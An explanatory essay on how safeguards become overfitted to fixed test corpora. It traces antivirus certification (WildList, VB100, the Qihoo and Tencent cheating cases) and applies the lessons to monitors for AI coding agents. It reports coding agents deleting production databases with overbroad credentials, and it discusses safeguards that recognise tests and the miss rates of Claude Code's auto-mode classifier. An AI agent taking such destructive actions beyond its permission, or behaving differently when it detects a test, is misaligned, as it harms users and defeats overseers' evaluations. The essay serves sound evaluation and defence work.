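# Overfitting Safeguards to Fixed Test Corpora: Antivirus Tests, Spam Filters and AI Agent Safeguards

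## Catch rates, planted tests and how a score becomes inflated

Antivirus programs, spam filters and checks on AI agents are all meant to let harmless things through and stop harmful ones. Testers usually measure how well a product stops harmful things by its catch rate, the share of harmful items in a test that it stops or flags. They gather items already known to be harmful, run the product on this test corpus and count. The method is cheap and easy to repeat. But if a product's makers know the corpus, or can learn about it from their scores, they can raise the catch rate without protecting anyone better. Antivirus testers ran into this problem long before anyone was building AI agents.

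### Signatures and comparative tests

Early antivirus programs recognised viruses by signature. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *signature* as a distinguishing pattern associated with an attack, such as a string of bytes in a virus. A vendor (the antivirus industry's word for the builder, the team that makes and tunes the product) obtained a copy of the virus, picked out such a string and sent it to customers' machines, where the program searched files for it. The pattern was so specific that it caused few false alarms but missed any virus with different bytes in that place.

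According to *Spotlight on security*, an article from the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, virus writers then produced polymorphic viruses, which change part of their own code and keep working. Vendors responded with generic definitions that cover several threats at once, then with heuristics that flag files resembling known malware, and later with behavioural detection, which monitors what a program does when it runs. These methods can detect viruses the vendor has never seen, which a signature for one file cannot do, but a plain catch rate counts both kinds of detection equally.

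In a comparative test, an outside laboratory runs many vendors' products against the same samples under the same conditions and publishes the results. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026) covers 20 products and 10,000 recent malware samples. According to the method section of AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026), the laboratory stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and tested at the beginning of March, with default settings and each product's latest updates. Vendors therefore had about a month to find the same samples elsewhere and add them to those updates. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026), which covers a separate test with 212 cases, warns that a product with a 100% score has blocked the widespread samples in that test but may still miss other threats.

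### Agents, safeguards and seeds

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by deleting a database, as well as answer questions. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database (the live one, which customers depend on) of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental firms. According to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account is reported in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider Railway.

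Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for trying out changes, when it hit a problem with its credentials. It found an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but carried broad permissions, and used it to delete a storage volume. The deletion required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. Railway later restored the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. In an earlier case reported by Fortune (2025), a software engineer claimed that an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

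The example from here on is a safeguard that should stop a coding agent from deleting a production database it can access. A safeguard is any check meant to stop or flag an AI agent's harmful action before it takes effect. It may be a fixed rule, a person who approves each command, or a second model. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, uses a second model, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. The second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed command, then allows or blocks the command. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from this model so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow a harmful command.

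It is hard to measure how often such a check fails, because a miss usually raises no alarm. text/plain's *Security Product Efficacy* (2025), a blog post about this problem in threat detection generally, lists four ways to look for misses: compare the product with its rivals, check the same items again days or weeks later, have an expert examine a small sample closely, or feed in a collection of known-bad files. It describes all four as imperfect. Waiting for real failures produces very little data. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of its agent overstepping what a user wanted, because each one required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a live session and someone to record it.

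Testers therefore plant seeds, which are known-harmful actions, to see whether the safeguard catches them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of this kind. A research vendor had 1,053 paid participants work through coding sessions in which they approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Participants refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

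### Four routes to overfitting, and one look-alike

Overfitting means doing better on the test corpus than on new items of the same kind, because the product was fitted to the corpus. Sharma and Lewis (2007), in *Enhancing the efficiency of learning-based spam filters*, describe a filter that keeps improving on its training samples while getting worse on messages it has not seen. They blame samples that do not represent real threats. Overfitting can also happen when the corpus starts as a good cross-section of harmful actions, because the builder may fix the product's failures on those particular actions and few others.

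It can happen in four ways.

*Recognising known samples.* The builder has the seeds, or learns what they are, and makes the safeguard match them. In the running example, a rule might block the exact command that drops the table `customers_prod` but allow a call that deletes the whole storage volume. Antivirus certification was vulnerable to this for years because it relied on the WildList, a shared list of viruses in circulation.

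*Contamination* occurs when test items, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. This can happen by accident when a tester publishes the items online and the next training run includes them with other text from the web.

A score becomes inflated when the builder scores many versions of the safeguard on the same planted tests and ships the one with the highest score. Some of that version's lead is luck on those tests. A tester can reduce the effect by limiting how many scores the builder gets and how detailed they are.

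In *test recognition*, the product detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. For example, a safeguard might become stricter whenever the database has an obviously invented name.

Ageing produces a similar-looking drop, but it happens because the threat changes while the product stays the same. Sharma and Lewis observed that a feature useful for spotting spam can become irrelevant within a few months as spammers change their methods. In *Large scale malware collection*, Canto, Dacier and colleagues likewise concluded that a corpus of viruses that represents the threat at one date may not do so later, and that a fixed corpus will give artificial results. In June 2008, VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines, was receiving a new malicious sample about every six seconds.

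A safeguard that catches every planted deletion in last year's corpus but misses many of this year's may have aged or may be overfitted. To find out which, the tester can write new deletions using only last year's techniques. A safeguard that has merely aged will catch them. An overfitted one will miss many of them, because it learned to recognise the specific examples in last year's corpus rather than dangerous deletions in general. A builder can fix ageing with an update, but an update aimed at the test corpus makes overfitting worse.

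### How much the score rises

Let *f* be the share of seeds that the builder already knows, *K* the catch rate on those, and *N* the catch rate on new ones. The reported rate *R* is then a weighted average:

$$R = fK + (1-f)N$$

A test might contain 200 planted actions, all attempts to destroy production data. The builder has seen 150 of them in earlier rounds. The other 50 are first-use seeds, which are new to both the safeguard and its builder in the round where they are scored.

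| Seeds | Number | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the builder | 150 | 147 | 98% |
| New | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 200 | 177 | 88.5% |

The reported catch rate is 88.5%, but the safeguard stops a new attempt to delete the database only 60% of the time. Subtracting *N* from both sides of the formula gives the inflation: *R* − *N* = *f*(*K* − *N*), here 0.75 × 38 points, or 28.5 points. The inflation grows with the share of known seeds and with the gap between the two rates, and it disappears if either is zero. A tester can lower *f* by regularly replacing old seeds with new ones.

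The builder has an incentive to catch the last three known seeds, because doing so would raise the reported catch rate to 90%, even though it might add nothing to protection. The scores can also rank products in the wrong order. A rival safeguard that catches 80% of both known and new seeds would score 80% and rank below the one that scored 88.5%, although the rival stops 80 of every 100 new deletions and the higher-scoring safeguard stops 60.

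The formula works only if the tester can tell known seeds from new ones, and contamination makes that harder. If 20 of the 50 supposedly new seeds had leaked into training data, and the safeguard caught 98% of those and 60% of the other 30, the measured "new" rate would be about 75% instead of 60%. The effect of repeated scoring is even harder to isolate, because the builder doesn't need to know any individual seed and the gain from luck is spread over the whole corpus. Test recognition can also inflate the score on seeds used for the first time, if the setting around them reveals that they are part of a test.

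A gap between two catch rates can show overfitting only if the new planted tests are of the same kind as the old ones and about as difficult. Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, and 17% of its 52 real cases of an overeager agent. The real cases posed a different problem. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the safeguard detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. The 17% is also only about nine actions, so a few cases either way would change the rate considerably.

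Published figures often mix known and new items without a count of each. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened auto mode against them. Apollo then tested again with a holdout, a set of attacks used only for scoring and not for development. Anthropic says the miss rate over the shared and held-out attacks together fell from 12% to 7%. That figure is an *R*, because it includes the known attacks. On the holdout alone, Anthropic says, auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. If the holdout's miss rate also began near 12%, it would have ended a little under 8%, so inflation in this case was probably small. Anthropic cautions against reading the 7% as a miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks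 were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

### Harmless controls

A safeguard that blocks every command scores 100% on any set of seeds, old or new, but makes the agent useless. A catch rate therefore can't show whether a safeguard is useful without the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that the safeguard stops or flags. To measure that rate, the tester has to mix harmless controls in with the seeds.

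Antivirus laboratories learned to insist on measuring false alarms alongside catch rates. AV-Comparatives has run a false-alarm test with its public malware tests since August 2008. Its *Details of False Alarms* (2026) calls a high malware score "effortless" for a vendor willing to accept false alarms, and says that clean files are needed to keep vendors from tuning their products only for tests. In its March 2026 results, false alarms on the same clean files ranged from 2 for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda. The laboratory begins to deduct marks above 10. *The Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018), from AMTSO, the antivirus industry's testing standards body, says that a product with a high catch rate and many false alarms may not be better than one that catches less and raises fewer false alarms.

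The trade-off is easy to see inside auto mode, which works in two stages. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic measured both on its 52 overeager actions and on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees:

| Auto mode | Harmful actions caught | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93.4% | 8.5% |
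| Both stages | 83% | 0.4% |

Anthropic chose the full system, although the first stage alone has a higher catch rate. Over 200 harmless calls, the first stage would wrongly block about 17, and the full system fewer than one.

Controls need to resemble the seeds. If every seed deletes something and every control only reads a file, a safeguard that blocks the word "delete" gets a perfect result. For the database example, good controls would include dropping a scratch table that the agent created, and deleting an old production table that the user had named and asked the agent to delete.

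A builder can also overfit to controls. AV-Comparatives reports in its article on false alarms that some vendors would like the clean set to consist entirely of common, digitally signed files already on their whitelists, the lists of programs their products always allow. The same weighted average applies here. If 900 of 1,000 controls are on the safeguard's list of approved commands and never trigger it, and it wrongly blocks 5% of the other 100, the measured false positive rate is 0.5%. That may be about right for a developer who mostly uses familiar commands, but a developer writing new tools will see a rate closer to 5%.

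## The WildList and VB100: certification on samples the vendors already held

In 1993 the antivirus researcher Joe Wells began listing the viruses that were infecting people's computers. Researchers already knew of thousands of viruses, but only a small percentage seemed to cause real infections. Testers came to rely on his list, called the WildList, and by 1999 some were certifying products using only the viruses on it. The VB100 award went to products that caught every virus in the test set drawn from the list, and most vendors could get copies of those viruses before the test began.

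### How a virus got onto the list

*The WildList—Still Useful?*, a 1999 conference paper by Bontchev, describes the procedure. Bontchev worked for the Icelandic antivirus company FRISK Software and was one of the list's volunteer reporters.

A user who found a virus might send a sample to an antivirus company. If a WildList reporter worked there, the reporter passed the sample on to the WildList Organization, which had taken over the list from Wells. The organization required a sample with every report because many scanners could not tell close variants apart. It put viruses sent in by two or more reporters in the first part of the list, and those sent in by only one in the second part, which certification tests ignored. A virus took at least a month to reach the list and then stayed for at least eight months, even if nobody reported it again.

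Marx and Dessmann (2007), of the German testing laboratory AV-TEST, reported in *The WildList is dead, long live the WildList!* that only 11 of the 84 reporters named on the May 2007 list had reported anything that month. They found that the WildList Organization had added an average of 13 samples a month since October 1995, while AV-TEST was now receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month. Each month's list came out about 40 days after the month ended.

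### How the samples reached the vendors

The list identified viruses only by name, often imprecisely. Bontchev recalls that his company's scanner, F-PROT, once lost marks for missing a virus called One_Half, although the company had made sure it detected the listed variant. The tester had used a different variant with the same name.

A shared set of samples would solve that problem, and the organization considered sending one to anyone who wanted to run a test. Bontchev objected that careless or malicious recipients might release the viruses, and the organization decided to supply only a small circle of people it trusted. The collection, which matched the WildList, became known as WildCore. In *The wild WildList*, Landesman (2007) called it the de facto standard for measuring reputable scanners. She wrote that vendors had to take part in sample sharing to build the library they needed to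 score well. She saw this as a good thing because sharing had improved detection across the industry.

Marx and Dessmann also objected that vendors received the samples with the list and could easily add detection for any they were missing before a test took place weeks later. Many testers used a list that was already three months old. The reason given in one test report was that this gave vendors time to add all the samples. Some samples in those tests could be five months old.

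The share of known samples, *f* in the earlier formula, was therefore close to 1, and the reported catch rate gave almost no information about how well a product detected new samples. The share was not exactly 1 for every vendor. AV-Comparatives' *The “undead” WildList* reports that some vendors did not receive WildCore and so took the test under different conditions from their rivals.

### The rules of the award

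Virus Bulletin, a British security publication that also runs a testing laboratory, set up the *VB100 certification* in 1998. When the certification used the WildList, a product had to detect every WildList sample in its default settings, both when a user asked for a scan and when the computer opened a file, according to eWeek's coverage of a 2008 test. It also had to raise no false alarms on a set of clean files.

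The second requirement prevented a vendor from passing by flagging everything. Under the first, vendors knew exactly which viruses they had to catch, and Bontchev reports that some acted on this. The list then held two or three hundred of the more than 43,000 known viruses. One major vendor, which he doesn't name, announced that it would concentrate on the listed viruses and treat the rest as secondary. Most products ended up scoring close to 100%, so the scores gave buyers little help in choosing between them.

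Viruses that were not on the WildList could still do damage. Bontchev describes how W97M/Ded.A, a Russian virus that had not been widespread until then, infected 3,500 workstations at an American customer of his company. Someone had downloaded the virus to test antivirus products and accidentally released it, and none of the products the customer used could detect it.

### What the critics objected to

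Much of the criticism concerned coverage. The WildList accepted only malware that copies itself, mainly viruses and worms. Marx and Dessmann cite figures from the vendor Panda for the first half of 2007, in which Trojan horses (malicious programs that don't spread by themselves) made up 83% of newly discovered malware and worms 8%. Such a list would leave out most threats even if the tester kept it secret. Poor coverage is therefore a separate problem from overfitting, though with either one a 100% score overstates a product's protection.

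Bontchev also questioned how viruses were chosen, because users mostly reported the ones their antivirus product could not handle. He describes an experiment by Alan Solomon, another antivirus researcher, with the virus Cascade.1701.A. Reports of it had almost stopped when Solomon released a version of his product that could no longer remove it, and many reports came in. The virus had been circulating all along, but users had not reported it because the popular products removed it without trouble.

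Vendors also had a reason not to report a virus, since it might then appear in their own next test. Bontchev suspected that some of them held back viruses their current products missed. His evidence was W97M/ColdApe.A, which sent a taunting email to the editor of Virus Bulletin each time it copied itself. After about 15 weeks the editor knew of hundreds of infected sites, many of them customers of large vendors, yet no other reporter had reported the virus. This suggests withholding, but by Bontchev's own figures, samples rarely reached reporters at all. He had received only two reports with samples of another virus that had infected tens of thousands of machines. Marx and Dessmann raised the same suspicion eight years later but called it "pure speculation".

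Abrams (2007), in *AV industry commments on anti-malware testing*, reported on a workshop in Reykjavik where researchers and testers agreed almost unanimously that the WildList no longer measured how well a product protects its users. Myles Jordan of Microsoft said there that the industry had kept the list so long because tests based on it were easy to pass. AV-Comparatives later wrote that most of the vendors' technical staff at the workshop had admitted this, and that the list suited marketing departments, certification bodies and vendors whose products would do badly on larger collections.

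AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives ran competing tests, so they stood to gain from the WildList's decline. Neither Bontchev nor Marx and Dessmann compared a product's catch rates on listed and unlisted viruses of similar difficulty, which would have shown any overfitting directly. They established that vendors could fit their products to the list and had good reason to, but it remains unknown how much higher catch rates were on listed viruses than on comparable new ones.

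### Seventeen failures on known samples

At the Reykjavik workshop, John Hawes, who ran tests for Virus Bulletin, responded to Jordan by asking why some products in every review missed samples if the test was so easy.

His question became more pressing the next year. According to eWeek, 17 of 37 products failed the VB100 test on Windows Vista Service Pack 1, including products from McAfee, Trend Micro and Sophos. McAfee's product missed one sample of the Virut virus. Sophos and Webroot, which used the same signatures, both missed some Virut variants. Trend Micro's product missed a few viruses and flagged a couple of clean files.

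Part of the explanation is the pass mark, which allowed no misses. The WildList of April 2008 held 678 samples. If a product catches each known sample independently with a probability of 99.9%, its chance of catching all 678 is 0.999^678, or about 51%. A vendor could therefore be very good at handling known viruses and still fail about half its tests. Real misses are not independent, since one faulty Virut signature can miss several samples at once, but the calculation shows how severe the rule becomes on a list of that length.

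The test files could differ from the vendors' samples of the same virus. Virus Bulletin's laboratory made new copies of complex viruses for its tests, and copies of a polymorphic virus such as Virut differ from one another. A signature for only the vendor's sample would not have been enough to detect them. For these viruses, a product had to generalise to some extent, from one copy of a virus to other copies of the same virus. The equivalent for an agent safeguard would be a known deletion command with a different table name.

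AV-Comparatives gave other reasons for failures, including false alarms, testers' errors, temporary bugs and very old viruses that were still on the list. In the Vista test, some vendors had been unable to get a copy of the service pack to test on beforehand. Microsoft released it shortly after the deadline for submitting products.

A miss on a known virus is still informative, because the vendor had the sample and the time to deal with it. Bontchev therefore concluded that a product that misses listed viruses is not worth considering, while one that catches them all is worth considering but not necessarily good. The Vista results suggest that rejecting a product for missing listed viruses is too strict for a single test. Paul Roberts, an analyst at The 451 Group, told eWeek's readers that BitDefender's failure hardly meant it protected people less well than Kingsoft, which had passed, because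 BitDefender relied more on detecting behaviour and the test rewarded signatures. Results also varied considerably between rounds. iTnews' *Latest VB100 malware test brings good news* reported that all but two vendors passed a December round on 64-bit Vista.

### The dispute of 2008

In June 2008 Trend Micro announced that it was withdrawing from VB100. In The Register's *Trend withdraws from 'irrelevant' VB100 anti-virus test* (2008), Raimund Genes, its chief technology officer for anti-malware, said the test ran without an internet connection and measured only pattern matching, although vendors had also come to rely on blocking suspicious behaviour. He also said vendors had to keep old signatures in their databases just to do well in VB100, which slowed their products. Seltzer (2008) had made a similar complaint a week earlier in *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem*. He found two Windows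 95 viruses on the April list, although vendors by then were seeking certification almost entirely for Windows XP and Vista.

Genes had an obvious motive to attack the test, since Trend Micro had entered two of the last five and failed both, according to Hawes in SC Magazine's *Trend Micro to boycott security tests*. Asked whether the withdrawal was sour grapes, Genes told the magazine that cynics would be "slightly right", though he told The Register that Trend Micro would have made the same criticisms if it had passed. His remark about old signatures still matters because it is a vendor executive's description of work done for the test and not for customers. Panda had already stopped taking part. Symantec stayed and defended the test, and a spokesman quoted in iTnews' *Symantec pledges support to VB100 tests* said that customers need third-party validation.

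Virus Bulletin answered in July with *A commitment to quality and reliability* (Hawes, 2008), which said that WildList tests had never been presented as proof that a product detects all malware, or as a way to rank products against each other. VB100 was meant to measure whether a vendor was competent, reliable and credible. Hawes agreed with the critics that vendors already had the samples, because there was so much sharing across the industry that "nothing on the list should be new to vendors". He wanted to know whether a vendor dealt with those samples every time, so he gave a single pass or failure little weight compared with a steady record over years.

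This was a reasonable defence of the test. Criminals were then selling fake antivirus programs that reported nonexistent infections, and such a program would be unlikely to pass VB100 once, let alone regularly. Landesman had argued a year earlier that this was the list's main value, since ordinary users had no other simple way to tell a real scanner from a fake one. But buyers inferred more than this from the claims on product boxes. AV-Comparatives noted that most people who read "100% detection" on a box did not understand that it referred to a particular month's WildList.

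### From every listed virus to 75% of a changing set

According to the security company Cyren, the WildList Organization released an extended list in August 2011 that also included malware unable to copy itself, and Virus Bulletin planned to use it in VB100. Virus Bulletin later replaced what it called its "all-or-nothing" pass criteria with small allowances in version 1.1 of its *VB100 methodology*, which it expected to permit 12 to 16 missed samples and 9 or 10 false alarms. Version 1.3 replaced the WildList with a set of recent malware that Virus Bulletin compiles afresh at frequent intervals. Version 1.4 introduced grades, from A+ for at least 99.5% detection down to D for at least 75%.

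| VB100 rules | Malicious samples | Detection needed to pass | False alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before version 1.1 | WildList | 100% | None |
| Versions 1.1 and 1.2 | WildList | 99.5% | 0.01% |
| Version 1.3 | 1,000–2,000 recent samples | 99.5% | 0.05% |
| Version 1.4 | 1,000–2,000 recent samples | 75% | 0.05% |

Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors* still lists the thresholds of 75% and 0.05%. A Virus Bulletin test plan (2025) applies version 1.7 of the methodology to the 2026 tests and schedules each product for a test every three months. Under version 1.4, a vendor loses the certificate only after two failures in a row, which fits Hawes's view that one result means little.

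Whether a pass mark of 75% is easier to reach than one of 100% depends on the samples. The safeguard in the earlier example caught 98% of known seeds and 60% of new ones. Once its builder had patched the last few known seeds, it would score 100% on a test like the old VB100 and pass. On a set of only new seeds, it would score 60% and miss the 75% mark. The rival that caught 80% of both would fail the old test and pass the new one with a grade D.

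Virus Bulletin's present set lies somewhere between those extremes. It contains malware of various ages that the laboratory has recently encountered, and vendors may well have seen much of it elsewhere. After each test, a vendor receives the hashes (digital fingerprints) of the files its product missed and can ask for a limited number of the files themselves. In 2008 Hawes expected vendors to know every sample in advance, but the laboratory now treats prior knowledge as a problem. If it has to share test samples with a vendor while fixing a technical fault, it can postpone the test under version 1.4 until it has a set that includes samples the vendor doesn't know.

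The laboratory also acknowledges that it tests little of each product. VB100 is a static test, which presents files to the product without running them. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs* explains that this leaves protections such as behavioural analysis and the blocking of dangerous web addresses untested. A product with a grade C may therefore protect its users as well as one with an A+, and the laboratory advises readers not to compare results between products. However, static testing takes so little work that the test can cover 100,000 clean files. A product at the 0.05% limit for false positives would raise about 50 false alarms on a set that size. On 100 clean files it would probably raise none, and the tester would learn little about its false positive rate.

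### The EICAR file and other known samples

The EICAR test file is a short, harmless, public file that vendors have agreed to detect as if it were a virus, so that anyone can check whether a product is working without handling real malware. Under version 1.2 of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology*, the laboratory scanned a copy before each part of a test to confirm that the product was operating. The result did not count toward the score.

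The file works well for this purpose because every vendor knows it. If a product ignores it, the product is probably switched off, is badly configured or has failed to load its signatures. If the product flags it, the tester learns that scanning works but not whether the product can detect viruses, because a program that recognised only this file would also flag it.

A builder of agent safeguards can use the same kind of check. Before each round, the tester could have the agent try to delete a dummy database with a fixed name that everyone involved knows. If the deletion succeeds, the safeguard may not be connected to the agent's tools, and the tester should find out why the deletion succeeded before scoring anything. If the safeguard blocks it, the round can begin. The builder can safely write a special rule for the dummy, as long as nobody counts the result in the catch rate.

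A builder can also use a larger set of known seeds to check whether an update has broken something, which is close to the reliability that Hawes wanted VB100 to measure. If a safeguard caught 147 of 150 known seeds before an update and catches only 120 after it, the builder has good reason to suspect the update. A rise from 147 to 150 would be much less informative.

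## Products altered for the test, and verdicts copied from rivals

A vendor that fitted its product to the WildList still gave customers the same product that the laboratory tested. In 2015 three laboratories found that the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 had instead been submitting versions with different settings from the ones most of its customers had. Within days they also found that Tencent, another Chinese vendor, had built exceptions for one laboratory's speed test into its public product.

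### Qihoo 360's two sets of defaults

An antivirus product's engine is the part that decides whether a file is malicious, and vendors often license engines from one another. Qihoo's product contained four engines, including one from the Romanian company Bitdefender and one of Qihoo's own, called QVM.

AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin published their findings on 30 April 2015 in a joint statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*. Every version that Qihoo had submitted had the Bitdefender engine on by default and QVM off. As far as the laboratories could determine, every version generally available in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite defaults. They said their test data pointed to considerably weaker protection and a higher likelihood of false alarms for customers using those versions. Customers could change the engines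 themselves, but most people keep the default settings, so most tests use them too.

Qihoo admitted that for the tests it had turned on detection of cracked software and of keygens, which generate licence keys for pirated programs, and had directed the product's online lookups to servers closer to the laboratories. The laboratories say they had to ask several times about the engines before Qihoo confirmed that the tested configuration differed from the public default. They revoked every certification and ranking they had given Qihoo that year. Qihoo had just shared first place with Bitdefender and Kaspersky in an AV-TEST round, according to *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences* in Tom's Guide.

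In a statement reposted on a security forum, Qihoo 360 denied manipulating anything and said that it had explicitly declared the configuration when it submitted the product, and that the laboratories had confirmed it. This is hard to reconcile with the laboratories' account, although both could be true if Qihoo declared which engine was on without mentioning that customers got a different one. Qihoo also said that it left the outside engine off for the public because most of its users had less powerful computers, and that it had set this concern aside for the laboratories. That may be a good reason for the public default, but in giving it Qihoo conceded the main point, that the tests had measured protection most customers were not running.

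According to Tom's Guide, Qihoo argued on Facebook that the tests reflected the habits of Western users and counted add-ons that are popular and harmless in China as malware. It also said that all Chinese vendors modify their domestic versions for foreign laboratories. If Qihoo was right about the add-ons, Chinese users needed a different test, but they still could not learn much about their own product from a score for a different configuration.

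Qihoo then said it would leave all three laboratories' tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. It soon returned to one of them, AV-TEST. The laboratory's results page, *Qihoo 360 Total Security (Default Engine)*, shows nothing for Qihoo between December 2014 and August 2015, when an entry labelled "BD+QVM" appears.

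The same page gives some idea of how much the choice of engine can matter. In October 2017 AV-TEST scored one version of Qihoo's Total Security twice. It got 1 out of 6 for protection with its default engine and 4 with the Avira and Bitdefender engines, but this was more than two years after the dispute. In December 2014 a Qihoo product labelled "QVM" scored 5.5, the same as Qihoo's other entry in that round. If the label is accurate, QVM was then doing about as well as the alternative, though it's unclear how the label fits with the laboratories' finding that QVM was never on in the products Qihoo submitted. The laboratories established that the configurations differed, but the public scores don't show how much this raised Qihoo's results in early 2015.

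### How the laboratories found out

The laboratories may not have noticed Qihoo's settings by themselves. *US law firm probes China's anti-virus company Qihoo 360* (He, 2015) reports that, according to unnamed sources who spoke to China Daily, the investigation began after an article appeared on 20 April on a publishing platform run by Baidu, a rival of Qihoo. Its writer asked how AV-Comparatives could tolerate Qihoo's cheating. The laboratories could then compare the submitted versions with the ones Qihoo's customers used.

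Testers already usually used default settings, but they also needed to check that the tested copy had the same defaults as customers' copies. Computerworld reports that the laboratories got the software directly from Qihoo because it was not widely available outside China. Downloading it from Qihoo's website would not necessarily have helped, because the joint statement says that some of the altered versions were on "ostensibly public sections" of the company's sites. A tester needs to obtain a copy the way an ordinary customer in the vendor's main market would, and compare its settings with those of the submitted copy.

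That comparison would have found nothing wrong with Tencent's product. AV-TEST also measures how much an antivirus product slows a computer down, and Tencent's results in this test became much better from one month to the next. In iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* (2015), AV-TEST's chief executive, Andreas Marx, says that Tencent's scanner recognised the programs used for the measurements by their file names and no longer checked them. Some of these programs were well known, such as Acrobat Reader, but others were not. Each month the list of exceptions grew to include exactly the tools in the next benchmark.

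AV-TEST then renamed the tools, and Tencent's performance dropped significantly. This was a good check because very little changed except the names. The drop is evidence against an innocent explanation that a reader, drsolly, had suggested in a comment on Cluley (2015), *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests*. drsolly's suggestion was that a scanner can reasonably skip a file if it has already verified the contents and they have not changed. Renaming a file leaves its contents the same, so a scanner that worked this way should have stayed about as fast.

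According to Virus Bulletin's statement, which Cluley reproduces, all recent public versions of Tencent's products contained the exceptions. Customers got the tested product, but the exceptions gave them minimal benefit and could weaken their protection. If the scanner trusts any file called AcroRd32.exe, the name of the Acrobat Reader program, malware could use that name. The laboratories also revoked Tencent's affected 2015 awards. CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating* (2015) notes that both vendors had been among the top six in AV-TEST results released that March.

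A reader called drsolly, who said he had developed antivirus software 25 years earlier, argued that the case exposed a weakness in the test. He said a tester could give every file a random name before each round, using code that would take very little time to write. Another reader replied that Tencent had agreed to the test and then tried to cheat. Tencent was still responsible for what it did, but drsolly was right about the remedy, because random names would have made this particular list of exceptions useless from the start, without anyone having to notice the cheating and penalize it.

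### Flags and triggers

While investigating Qihoo, the laboratories also found flags marked with the names of several test laboratories in products from Baidu, Tencent and Qihoo. The flags implied that the products behaved somewhat differently depending on where they ran. Qihoo had accused Baidu and Tencent of altering their products. In their joint statement, the laboratories said they had found no evidence of a significant advantage for either company, and that in some cases the flags seemed to put the products at a disadvantage. Both companies gave what the laboratories considered good reasons for the flags.

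A flag with a laboratory's name is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a score is inflated. The explanation for Tencent's flags didn't fully clear the company, either. The laboratories had first looked at protection tests, and they found the exceptions for the speed test only when they examined performance.

A product can also do better in a test without containing any laboratory's name or file names. In 1997 McAfee accused a competitor, Dr Solomon's Software, of building a "cheat mode" into its scanner. Jakub Kaminski explains in a Virus Bulletin editorial (1997) that the scanner automatically switched on its heuristics after detecting eleven different infected files, and that the option to prevent this was undocumented. A reviewer who scanned a whole collection at once could therefore get a higher catch rate than one who scanned the same viruses separately.

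McAfee said it knew of no real customer with that many different infections on one machine, so the feature could only be there for reviewers. Dr Solomon's answered that a badly infected computer needed closer inspection, and that any user could turn on the heuristics by hand. The two companies were in a publicity war, and Virus Bulletin reported the next month that the British advertising regulator had upheld Dr Solomon's complaint against a McAfee advertisement. Kaminski thought the feature was obviously more useful in reviews than in real life, but considered it silly to condemn a method that detected more viruses.

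The vendor's intention remains a matter of allegation, but the effect on the measurement is clear. A customer with one infected file would have run the scanner without its heuristics, while a reviewer with hundreds would mostly have tested it with them on. If the reviewer had scanned each sample on a fresh machine, the test would have measured the product the customer used.

### Verdicts copied from rivals

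A vendor can also catch known samples without analysing them, by copying other vendors' verdicts. VirusTotal made this easy by sharing its results with security companies.

Kaspersky, a Russian vendor, set out to show that other vendors were copying rivals' verdicts. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2015), which quotes a Reuters investigation, VirusTotal was told that Kaspersky considered ten harmless files malicious, in an experiment that involved a German computer magazine. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared all ten dangerous. Those figures come from a presentation Kaspersky gave to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. A later statement by Kaspersky Lab (2015) says it uploaded 20 harmless files, and neither account explains the difference.

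Boris Sharov, the head of the rival Russian vendor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity about a similar experiment. His company sent a testing laboratory two clean files that it had slightly modified, told the laboratory they were clean and asked how its system classified them. Seven antivirus products immediately flagged the files as malicious. A week later half of the products flagged them, although Dr.Web never had.

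Dr.Web's result is weaker evidence of copying. The first seven products and some of the later ones may have made their own mistakes, since unfamiliar files often cause false alarms. Sharov was also recalling an experiment from more than three years earlier. Both companies had an interest in showing that competitors depended on other people's work.

An unplanned mistake gives clearer evidence of copying. In March 2010 Panda Security published a harmless file so that users could check whether its product was connected to the company's servers. Ten days after Panda's own detection appeared, Kaspersky's engine wrongly identified the file as a Bredolab backdoor, a specific kind of malware. By mid-May another 22 engines on Panda's list flagged the file, 14 of them as Bredolab. Vendors analysing a harmless file independently might raise some false alarms, but it is very unlikely that so many would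 choose the same wrong name.

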